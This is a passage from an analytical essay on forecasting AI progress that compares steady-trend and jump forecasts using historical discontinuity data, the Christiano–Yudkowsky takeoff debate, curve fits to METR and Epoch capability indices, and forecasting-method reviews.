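If all this holds, the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts a jump, because they have to assume more than someone who predicts a steady trend. A steady trend requires only that whatever has driven progress so far keeps driving it.

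This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the steady forecast also makes an assumption. It rules out a jump, so it assumes that no special cause will produce one. Grace listed several such causes that people had proposed for AI. Software may be unusually open to big insights, developers can use a new algorithm without building a factory, intelligence may rest on a few simple ideas, and AI may speed up its own development. The burden of proof therefore depends on how often such causes produce jumps, which is an empirical question.

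The averaging argument fails if one contribution can outweigh all the rest, or if contributions depend on one another, as when a new chip makes a dozen methods practical at once. It also applies less well to the frontier, because a record depends on one model rather than an average over many.

### Counting jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts spent several years collecting cases of sudden progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

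The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years. The jump is therefore 95 years. The study counted jumps of more than ten years, and called those of more than 100 years large. A jump was "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts (2015), a page last updated in 2021, gives the counts:

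| | All jumps over 10 years | Large | Robust | Robust and large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 robust large jumps, because one event can break several records. The events included the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

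Nearly a third of the trends had a robust large jump, but the researchers went looking for jumps. They started from about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have progressed suddenly, some submitted for a bounty, and preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats the frequencies it found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

Whether jumps are counted per year or per data point matters as much as the selection. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of a robust large jump in any year, while 1.4% of new data points produced one. Epoch's refitted ECI has 17 record scores over four years, so its chance of at least one such jump is 0.4% at the yearly rate and 21% at the rate per data point. Neither rate applies easily to AI, because many of the historical trends run for centuries with few records, while AI sets several records a year. Grace also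 calculated that robust large jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in an average trend.

The disputed jumps in AI are also far smaller than the ones AI Impacts counted. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the ECI frontier by 6.6 points in a day, about ten months of progress at the 8.3 points a year that Epoch found before April 2024. A ten-year jump at that rate would be 83 points, more than the distance from Gopher in 2021 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. For the time horizon, a ten-year jump at one doubling every seven months would be 17 doublings, roughly the range of METR's original tasks. The AI Impacts study is therefore good evidence against expecting an enormous leap, but almost no evidence on whether a one-year jump is unusual.

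Its two AI trends were smooth by this standard. The best chess programs never jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend between 1984 and 2018, and Grace found even a score four years ahead eye-catching. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate in 2012, was only a few years ahead, although the researchers had just two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

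The choice of curve changed some results dramatically. The researchers normally extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential, without searching for a better fit. On that basis, the SS Great Eastern, an enormous steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of Royal Navy ships, which stood in for ships in general, had been growing more like a hyperbola. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead, and the naval series had no jumps of more than ten years. An accelerating curve can remove a jump from the past and still be a terrible forecast. This hyperbola implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but it apparently took about 40 years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

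Some jumps needed no special cause. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they couldn't set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the fastest liners, so the record jumped even though aeroplanes had improved gradually. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, which Grace points out could have been predicted by someone following rocket speeds. All-or-nothing benchmarks can likewise turn gradual improvement in AI into sudden jumps in scores.

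Jumps also tended to come with changes in the growth rate. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump may make further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method probably creates part of the pattern, because the researchers usually did not change the expected rate until the third point of a faster trend. The first two points could therefore count as jumps only because growth had sped up.

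The strongest support for smoothness comes from comparing kinds of metric. Trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 2 large jumps each, compared with 0.3 for all other trends. The six trends that tracked a product's overall performance had none. Buyers and builders presumably push harder for overall performance than for size for its own sake, which leaves fewer large gains to find by chance. But six trends is a very small sample, and it is debatable whether an AI index measures overall performance or a bundle of features.

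### Who chooses the trend line?

AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in writing in 2021 whether AI capabilities would grow smoothly or jump suddenly. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful over years, with each powerful system following a slightly weaker one. Yudkowsky thought a decisive system could appear without a predecessor that did even a tenth as much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

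They tested their views on the board game Go, where DeepMind's programs had overtaken the best humans within a few years. Christiano estimated that Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind's strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress at the earlier rate, made in five years, which put the program 11 years ahead of the trend. He reduced this lead because the program used more hardware and because games against copies of itself exaggerate rating gains. He first estimated the remaining lead at about five or six years, and his final estimate was ten.

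Yudkowsky suspected that the trend was a product of hindsight. Someone who knows the outcome can try several units until one makes the past look predictable, and Christiano had first counted progress in stones, the handicap that a stronger Go player gives a weaker one. Yudkowsky also thought that people who like smooth graphs could always find an industry that has one. Christiano replied that the chart of earlier Go progress dated from 2014, before DeepMind's breakthrough. This answers the objection for that chart, but not in general. Christiano's own estimate doubled to ten years as he adjusted it, which is exactly AI Impacts' cut-off for calling something a jump.

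Nuclear weapons give Yudkowsky a better example. He remarked that somebody could surely find a graph on which even the atomic bomb was on trend, such as destruction per dollar spent by the whole weapons industry. AI Impacts had checked something close to this. In energy per unit of weight, the bomb was a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. In cost-effectiveness it wasn't clearly progress, although the cost data are poor. Both measurements can be correct. Whether the bomb was a jump depends on the metric, so a forecaster who wants credit for predicting smoothness has to name the metric beforehand.

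Christiano's theory was that jumps happen where few people have been trying, because easy gains remain, and become rarer as money and researchers arrive. Go, for example, had mostly been worked on by individual programmers and small teams until DeepMind assigned a large team to it. He expected the most important AI work to attract enormous investment and therefore to progress smoothly. One reader objected that the theory depends on where one draws the boundary of a field, since small companies regularly beat large ones that spend far more. This objection is stronger for historical cases, where one can draw the boundary to fit the known result, than for the ECI or the time horizon. Those two measures track some of the most heavily funded work in the world, so Christiano's theory clearly predicts that they will rise smoothly.

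Yudkowsky argued that continuous causes can have sudden effects. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the neutron population falls to about one 20,000th of its starting size after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the population grows to 22,000 times its starting size. The second pile needs only slightly more fuel or a slightly better layout than the first. He thought self-improving AI might cross a similar threshold.

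Christiano agreed that AI could speed up AI research, a feedback that the AI 2027 scenario also represents with an accelerating curve. He expected the speedup to be fast but smooth, with the pace of research doubling over about a year, then again in six months, then in three. The two disagreed about how long the approach to the threshold would take, and a general preference for simple curves can't settle that.

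Yudkowsky also objected to where Christiano put the burden of proof. Christiano had assumed smooth progress and found weaknesses in each argument for a sudden change, but an essay could also assume a sudden change and find weaknesses in each argument for smoothness. Yudkowsky was right that a default needs its own evidence, though Christiano had some from the record of earlier technologies. Christiano also asked him for near-term predictions that would distinguish their views. Yudkowsky offered few, because he thought many paths were possible before the end. Each time progress turns out to be smooth, he therefore loses ground under marginal likelihood to a forecaster who bet on the smooth path.

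### A smooth total with sudden parts

Smooth totals don't prove that their causes are smooth, as the random advances at the start of this section show. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) use this point to argue that METR's exponential may be about to end. They use the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

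They began by fitting a single sigmoid, or logistic curve, to the time horizon in raw minutes. The fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR had dismissed this shape in its first paper because its own fit put the inflection far in the future. Adding a few more months of models moved it into the past, which mainly shows how unstable such estimates are.

Their second model separates the ability of the underlying language model from the contribution of reasoning:

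horizon = γ₁ × base(t) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(t))

The reasoning term is zero for models that aren't trained to reason, and the two γs set the scale. In the main version, both parts are sigmoids. The idea is that base models improved rapidly and then slowed, while reasoning arrived in time to keep the total growing. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The total then levels off unless something new comes along.

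Very little data supports the base curve's date. The last model in the data that clearly doesn't reason is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, a month before the supposed inflection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without reasoning, and the other later models all reason. From then on the data show only the product of base progress and reasoning's contribution, so faster base progress with a smaller contribution from reasoning could fit nearly as well.

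Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and x is time. Before time 0, all k parts contribute and f grows roughly like the exponential eᵏˣ. Between time 0 and the last inflection, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), the rising side of a bell curve. After the last inflection, f stays between 1/4 and 1. With three parts spaced 4 units apart, the growth rate is about 3 at first, 2 between the first and second inflections, 1 between the second and third, and then almost zero.

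The proof is valid, but the growth it describes doesn't match the historical data. A sigmoid's proportional growth rate always falls, and a product's rate is the sum of its factors' rates, so the product in the theorem steadily slows down on a logarithmic scale. METR's data show a straight line on that scale that, if anything, got steeper in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce this because its equation contains a "1 +", missing from the theorem, that lets reasoning add almost nothing at first and a great deal later. Staggered factors can sustain an exponential only if new ones keep arriving, not if all of them are present from the start.

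### What the errors measure

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by their mean squared error on the data used to fit them. The square root of each value is that curve's typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Curve parameters | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 3 | Error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, sigmoids | 6 | Likelihood of task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
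| METR's exponential | 2 | Error in log minutes | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, splines | 14 | Likelihood of task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | 6 | Likelihood of task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

(Splines are flexible curves made of polynomial pieces.)

An error measured in raw minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% miss is 16 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of about 160 minutes, but only half a minute for GPT-4, which has a horizon of about five. Squared, these misses are 256 and 0.25, so the first counts about a thousand times as much. A new fit of the single sigmoid to METR's published horizons for these models nearly reproduces the error in the table, and gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds. That is wrong by a factor of around 15, which would be one of the worst misses on the chart on a logarithmic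 scale, but it adds less than 2 to the mean squared error.

The comparison was also unfair to METR's exponential, which METR had fitted to logarithms rather than raw minutes. Refitting an exponential to raw minutes lowers its error from 340 to about 90. The sigmoid's error is still lower, but the gap shrinks by more than three quarters.

The problem is clearest in the last row of the table, which shows the model with two exponentials. If the contribution of reasoning is set to zero, this model becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error is more than eight times as large, which must be due to how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They maximized the likelihood of the task results, with priors on the parameters, instead of minimizing the error in minutes. The table therefore can't show that sigmoids describe progress better than exponentials.

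Ge and colleagues recognize most of this. They call the comparison with METR "not rigorous" because their models have more parameters, and they list the different fitting methods and the lack of new test data as limitations. They consider both levelling off and continued exponential growth plausible. They are bolder in the title and in the abstract, where they state that the data don't support exponential growth.

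The paper gives no figure for the single sigmoid's ceiling, but a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The record-setting models on either side of June 2025 had METR horizons of about 90 and 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. The new fit gives 205. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the month of the preprint, and reached about 12 hours. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, but even if that raised the ceiling by half, to about five hours, Opus 4.6's horizon would be more than twice the ceiling.

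The model with separate base and reasoning curves does a little better. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so a high score in February counts about equally against both. At one doubling every seven months, the exponential gives a horizon of under three hours in February 2026, a quarter of what METR estimated for Opus 4.6. A faster exponential fits the result, and so would a reasoning curve with a later inflection and a higher ceiling. Because forecasters can move the plateau later whenever the data require it, the model is hard to refute, and its date for the plateau deserves little confidence.

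### One assumption or many

The idea behind the paper still holds even though its curve failed. Ge and colleagues suggest reading METR's extrapolation as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep replacing those that no longer produce gains. On this reading, "the exponential continues" is short to state but assumes a long series of future breakthroughs.

A faster trend requires more breakthroughs in the same period. Suppose each breakthrough multiplies the time horizon by ten, or 3.3 doublings, before it is exhausted. The next breakthrough then has to arrive within about two years if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and within about 13 months if it doubles every four. AIC applies the same complexity penalty to both exponentials because each has two parameters, even though the faster one requires more frequent breakthroughs.

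Whether the promises make the forecast improbable depends on how one counts them. The forecast requires only that some project fill each gap, which is far more likely than a list of particular breakthroughs all happening. If ten independent projects could each fill a gap, and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. The chance of filling three such gaps in a row is 71%. The levelling-off forecast also makes assumptions, since it requires all of those projects to fail or come too late.

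Defenders of extrapolation make a similar point in online discussions. They argue that critics who identify a bottleneck are often right that a method will stop producing gains, but then something the critics hadn't considered takes over and the overall trend continues. The common cause of these successive gains is the money and talent that move to whatever works next. If that is the real driver, "the exponential continues" is close to a single assumption.

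A smooth-trend forecast assumes that breakthroughs will keep coming and that each will arrive on time and be about the right size. Otherwise the trend will bend even though progress continues. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, and gives the airspeed record as an example of an S-curve in technology. The essay attributes the record to three or four generations of technology. AI Impacts found that the record didn't rise at a constant pace across these generations. It rose by 16 miles per hour a year before a British test aircraft broke it in 1956, and by 129 a year afterwards. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been far too low, even though new generations did arrive.

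We can't tell from AI's record how reliably breakthroughs arrive. Ge and colleagues identify two waves, the scaling of base models and the addition of reasoning, and two arrivals are very little evidence about a rate. The best argument for a single assumption would be evidence about the common driver, which a good straight-line fit doesn't provide. An example would be evidence on whether research spending still produces new methods as quickly as before.

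Some forecasters add a weak prior that growth trends will slow sooner rather than later. A thousand people whose numbers grew by 0.9% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years, so the growth has to stop at some point. Practical limits usually stop growth long before physical ones would. One participant in an online discussion therefore weakly favoured an early slowdown, but thought that knowledge of the mechanism behind a trend should normally outweigh this prior. A simple rule illustrates how weak the prior is. If a trend has lasted seven years and nothing else is known about it, the rule gives it an even chance of lasting another seven and about an 88% chance of lasting one more. A forecaster who uses this rule would put some probability on a slowdown within a few years, but wouldn't expect one next year.

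Researchers have had the same argument about historical data on economic growth, which cover a much longer period. In a 2000 paper, Hanson described world output as a sequence of exponential modes, from hunting to farming to industry, each at least a hundred times faster than the last. So the revolutions he cited in 2008 as examples of gradual change are breaks in the trend when seen over thousands of years. In 2020, David Roodman proposed a single process in which output feeds back into its own growth, following a roughly hyperbolic path disturbed by random shocks. This needs no separate explanation for each revolution, but it tends towards infinite output within decades. Ben Garfinkel replied that year that estimates of output before the modern era are too unreliable to establish a hyperbola, and that the industrial revolution may have been a distinct transition with its own causes. If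 he is right, Roodman's single process is simpler than Hanson's sequence of modes mainly because the data that could contradict it are missing.

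## Whether simpler forecasts predict better

Track records can help show which kind of forecast comes true more often, which arguments about causes can't settle. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. The gap was similar for judgment, extrapolation, causal models and combined forecasts.

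### What the review counted as simple

Green and Armstrong call a procedure simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it. Users should be able to explain the method, how the model represents earlier knowledge, how its parts relate, and how the forecast would help them decide. The number of variables doesn't matter. One of their simple methods predicts US presidential elections from 27 equally weighted variables, and its errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical regression model it drew on. They also consider an average of many forecasts simple, but Bayesian methods complex because most people can't follow them.

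This idea of simplicity differs from counting parameters, although the two sometimes agree. The election model has many variables, but fixing the weights in advance leaves few parameters to estimate. A quadratic and a straight line are about equally easy to understand, so the review is little help in choosing between them for the ECI.

The 27% figure also depends on Green and Armstrong's own judgment of which methods were simple, and one group of researchers disputed the review's reading of their neural-network results. Green and Armstrong asked other forecasters for counterexamples but left out most of the studies people proposed, typically because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables. They call their estimates crude and don't claim that the review was comprehensive. A less careful popular summary in Wharton Magazine says that violations of Occam's razor "have all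 been harmful", but the complex method won in 16 of the 97 comparisons.

Many of the comparisons also matched a simple method with a good reputation against the average of a mixed group of complex ones. The review's figures from the M-competitions, a series of public forecasting contests, show how much this can affect the results. In the first contest, published in 1982, the two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than 16 more complex methods. In the second, a similar group of simple methods had 27% less error than the complex ones, and in the third, published in 2000, the advantage was about 1%. Green and Armstrong think that contestants had learned by then which complex methods failed and had stopped entering them. If so, the simple methods' earlier advantage came mostly from being compared with bad complex methods.

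Complex methods won the next two contests. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, the winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a weighted average that gives recent data more weight. It beat the organizers' main benchmark, the average of three smoothing methods, by nearly 10%. The six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than that benchmark. In the M5 competition of 2020, teams forecast sales at Walmart. The winner used machine learning and had 22% less error than the best benchmark, but more than 90% of the teams failed to beat that benchmark.

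The winners of these contests could learn from thousands of related series. A forecaster of AI progress has one ECI frontier with about 20 record scores, so a method with many parameters has much less to learn from. The earlier contests are a better guide than M5 in that respect. They are still a poor guide in another, because many of their series were business and economic data on which "no change" is a strong forecast, while the ECI has gained more than 10 points a year since 2024.

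### Forecasting after a break

Extending a long, steady trend predicts well while the underlying process stays the same, but if that process changes abruptly, the forecasts keep missing in the same direction. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that unexpected shifts in the level of a series cause most serious forecast failures, and that crude rules can then predict better than a well-specified model.

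Suppose a series has long fluctuated around 100 and now fluctuates around 110, and nobody has noticed. A model fitted to the old data predicts that half of any departure from 100 will disappear by the next period, so after a value of 110 it predicts 105. Its forecasts will be about 5 too low on average until someone refits it. A forecaster who repeats the latest value predicts 110 and is right on average.

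In a commentary on a paper about flu forecasts, the econometrician Jennifer Castle proved that repeating the latest value has no expected bias in the period after an undetected shift in the mean, while the model that would have been best without the shift is biased. Katsikopoulos and colleagues discuss this result in their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*. Castle calls a model's ability to follow such changes adaptability, and she cites cases where complex models were more adaptable than simple ones. A straight line through ten years of data, for example, is simple but adapts very slowly, so a forecast's protection from a break comes from its adaptability rather than its simplicity.

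The flu data show the benefit of adaptability in practice. Google Flu Trends estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for flu from 45 search terms, chosen from 50 million. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared it with several one-line rules over more than eight years of weekly data:

| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Latest value plus 44% of the latest change | 0.17 |
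| Latest value plus all of the latest change | 0.19 |
| Latest value | 0.20 |
| Regression on the latest value | 0.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |

The 44% came from three earlier years of data, but its exact value hardly mattered, since every value from 0 to 100% gave an error between 0.17 and 0.20. But these predictions were for a single week, and errors in a trend compound over longer periods, so a rule that works a week ahead may not work for forecasts a year ahead.

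The reply also distinguishes between tests where the new data come from the same population as the old, as AIC assumes, and tests where the population may have changed, as with any forecast of the future. A rule without adjustable parameters can't overfit in either kind of test, but if the population hasn't changed, it will often predict less accurately than a model that uses more of the data.

### How much old data to drop

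A forecaster who suspects a break in the trend can discard older scores, which reduces bias but leaves fewer scores to average out the noise. For example, an index might gain 2 points a quarter up to the eighth score and 4 points a quarter after that, with a random error in each score that has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. After the 12th score, the forecaster fits a straight line and uses it to predict the trend two quarters ahead.

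| Scores used | Average miss | Scatter from noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | −5.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Last 8 | −3.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Last 6 | −1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Last 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Last 3 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Last 2 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

(The typical error is the square root of the squared miss plus the squared scatter.)

The last five scores all lie on the new trend, so a line through them has no bias. Adding one older score still reduces the typical error slightly, from 2.01 to 1.97, because the drop in noise outweighs the added bias. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that this can happen more generally, so a forecaster who knows the date of a break shouldn't automatically discard everything before it. With noisier scores, it helps to keep more of the old data.

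If the trend had no bend, the average miss would be zero in every row and all of the error would come from scatter. Using all 12 scores would then be best by a wide margin. The right window therefore depends on whether the trend bent, which is the question in dispute.

### Epoch's eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this on AI data by asking which curves predicted scores that they hadn't been fitted to. It compared eight:

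| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 |
| Line with an optional bend | a single line, or a bent one if BIC prefers it | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | 4 |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | 3 |
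| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

None of the eight forecasts has a ceiling, and Epoch prevented the log-augmented line and the quadratic from bending downwards. So only the bent line and the reasoning split could show a slowdown, by having a lower slope later on.

The four capability measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Because the time horizon was in logarithms, the exponential curve in the table means that the horizon's growth rate grows exponentially.

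Epoch prepared each dataset in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record on release, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best available score on every day. The fourth did the same but drew straight lines between records, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

Each test began with a short training period, which ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for the time horizon. Epoch fitted all eight curves to the data from that period, measured how far they missed the later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. This expanding window resembles how a forecaster works over the years. Epoch measured errors at the next observation and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose six months as the main forecast period before comparing the results.

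The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level on these measures and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. On WeirdML, the single line predicted best. Epoch suggests that this benchmark didn't show the speed-up because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the settings in which developers had been training them. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

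The single line had the fewest parameters, but it predicted worse on three of the four measures than a curve with twice as many. That is fairly good evidence against automatically preferring the forecast with the fewest parameters for this period. It is weaker evidence for the split itself, because a test of this kind can't remove hindsight from the choice of candidates. In June 2024 nobody outside the laboratories would have proposed separate lines for reasoning models, since none had been released. Epoch's account doesn't explain what the split predicted before there were enough reasoning models to fit a second line.

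To find out which curves came close to winning, Epoch ranked them again after removing one observation at a time, or one 10% block of the daily data. A curve joined the best-performing set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 observations or fewer, beating the winner once is enough, so runners-up can qualify easily. Epoch calls this technique approximate. Like the forum user's test of METR's horizons, it keeps nearly all the data in each trial, so it can't show how the eight curves would rank over a different two-year period. Successive training windows also predict many of the same scores.

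### Whether the winner depends on the horizon

Epoch's written conclusions don't say whether the ranking changes at 3, 9 or 12 months, for which the errors appear only in an interactive chart. A smaller calculation with cruder rules shows that it can. It uses the record scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, starting with GPT-4, and predicts the ECI frontier from three dates with five rules:

- The frontier stays where it is.
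- The frontier follows a line through all the records so far.
- The frontier follows the same line, shifted so that it starts from the current frontier. Clements and Hendry recommend corrections of this kind after a shift.
- The frontier follows a line through the last five records.
- The frontier follows the average of the two unshifted lines.

The table gives each forecast's error in ECI points. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

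| Made on 1st of | Months ahead | No change | All records | All, shifted | Last five | Average of the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | 3 | −2.0 | −5.5 | +0.1 | +4.3 | −0.6 |
| Jan 2025 | 6 | −4.8 | −6.3 | −0.7 | +7.1 | +0.4 |
| Jan 2025 | 12 | −12.4 | −9.6 | −4.0 | +11.0 | +0.7 |
| Jul 2025 | 3 | −2.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| Jul 2025 | 6 | −7.6 | −2.7 | −1.6 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
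| Jul 2025 | 12 | −15.0 | −4.3 | −3.1 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Jan 2026 | 3 | −3.5 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Jan 2026 | 6 | −7.4 | −2.2 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Average size of error | | 6.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The line through all records was too low every time, as expected after a speed-up. A line through only the last five records adapts faster to a change of slope, but it overshoots after a jump. It was too high in January 2025 because OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 had just lifted the frontier by more than 12 points in three months, which raised the line's projected growth to nearly 23 points a year.

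The ranking of the rules also depends on how far ahead they forecast. Starting from January 2025, "no change" beat both unshifted lines at three and six months but was the worst of the five rules at 12 months. Starting from July 2025, the line through all records did better than the line through the last five at three months, but worse at six and 12 months.

Shifting the long line to the current frontier cut its average error by about two thirds without adding a parameter fitted to the old scores. The shift corrected the line's level but left its slope too low, so its forecasts still fell behind over a year. Averaging the two lines did best overall, which fits the good record of combined forecasts in Green and Armstrong's review and the M4 contest. Its margin was partly luck, because two large errors in opposite directions cancelled in January 2025. The table illustrates the trade-offs but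 is less useful for identifying the best rule, because it covers only eight overlapping forecasts of a single series and uses scores that Epoch refitted later.

### Scaling laws with breaks built in

Researchers who study how AI performance changes with scale have met the same problem. The usual scaling law is a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Some results bend on those axes, so Ethan Caballero, Kshitij Gupta, Irina Rish and David Krueger proposed a formula with breaks in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one break it is

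y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here y is the model's error, and x is the amount of computing power, training data or parameters. The error can't fall below a, and b scales the part above a. When x is far below the break at d₁, the last bracket is close to 1, so this part falls as x to the power −c₀. Far above the break, it falls as x to the power −(c₀ + c₁). For example, if c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.2, a tenfold increase in x removes about 21% of the error above a when x is far below the break, and 50% when x is far above it. The value of f₁ sets how gradual the change is.

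Each break adds another bracketed factor to the formula and three parameters: a location, a change of slope and a sharpness. By parameter count, the formula quickly becomes complex, since an unbroken law has three parameters and a law with two breaks has nine.

Caballero and colleagues fitted several formulas, including the broken law, to results from smaller scales and checked their predictions at larger ones. The broken law extrapolated best on about 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, ahead of formulas with fewer parameters. More parameters can therefore improve prediction when the data contain the bend and are clean enough to locate it. Researchers can get such data by training a series of small models using the same method, but nobody can do that for the ECI frontier.

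The formula can't predict a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. Within the data, the bracket is still almost exactly 1, so any such break fits equally well, whatever its d₁ and c₁. The formula can describe a past break and continue the new slope, much as Epoch's bent line does.

Later work suggests that such surprises are common when researchers predict abilities instead of loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as its choice of data, could also change the shape of the trend. A formula that extrapolates well in one setting may need testing again in another.

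### The forecast for 2026

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the frontier score rose by 8.3 points a year before a bend in 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it. The last record in its data was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.99. At the faster rate, the frontier should have gained 12.2 points by 3 September 2026, reaching 166.2. GPT-6 Astra, released that day, scored 166.

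The match is slightly less exact than it looks, because Epoch has since refitted the index. By September 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had dropped to 153.06. Other scores went up. ProPakistani reported Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160 when Fable 5 set its record in June, and by September they stood at 162.5 and 161.7. A fair comparison takes the starting score and the later scores from the same edition, as far as possible:

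| Record-setter | Date | Observed score | Forecast at 15.5 a year | Forecast at 8.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 154.0 | 153.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 156.4 | 154.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 157.6 | 155.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.7 | 156.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 161.6 | 157.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | 159.7 |

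The faster rate predicted every record to within about 2 points, while the slower one ended more than 6 points short. Epoch fitted the bend before any of these scores existed, so this is probably the best single piece of evidence that the faster rate lasted beyond 2025. It doesn't show whether the cause was better AI or a change in what the tests measure, which Lewis suspects was behind the original speed-up, because either could sustain the faster rate.

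The result also depends on the date of the check, because a new record means the frontier has just risen. At the end of August, the frontier was still 162.5, nearly 3 points below the projection, so anyone checking then might have concluded that growth was slowing.

The test also can't distinguish between the faster curves, because their September forecasts differ by less than 4 points and Fable 5's uncertainty interval is wider than that.

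A more recent score could count against the straight-line forecast. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, lists a frontier score of 174. Epoch's September line doesn't reach that level until April 2027, so a model that scored 174 in 2026 would be more than three months early. But the two charts may not be comparable, because Globaia gives GPT-4 a starting score of 122, which matches Epoch's September figure for the June 2023 version and not the March version that set the record. Even if they are comparable, 174 lies inside Epoch's 90% interval for dates from mid-November 2026 onwards.

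## Ranking forecasts of the rate of progress

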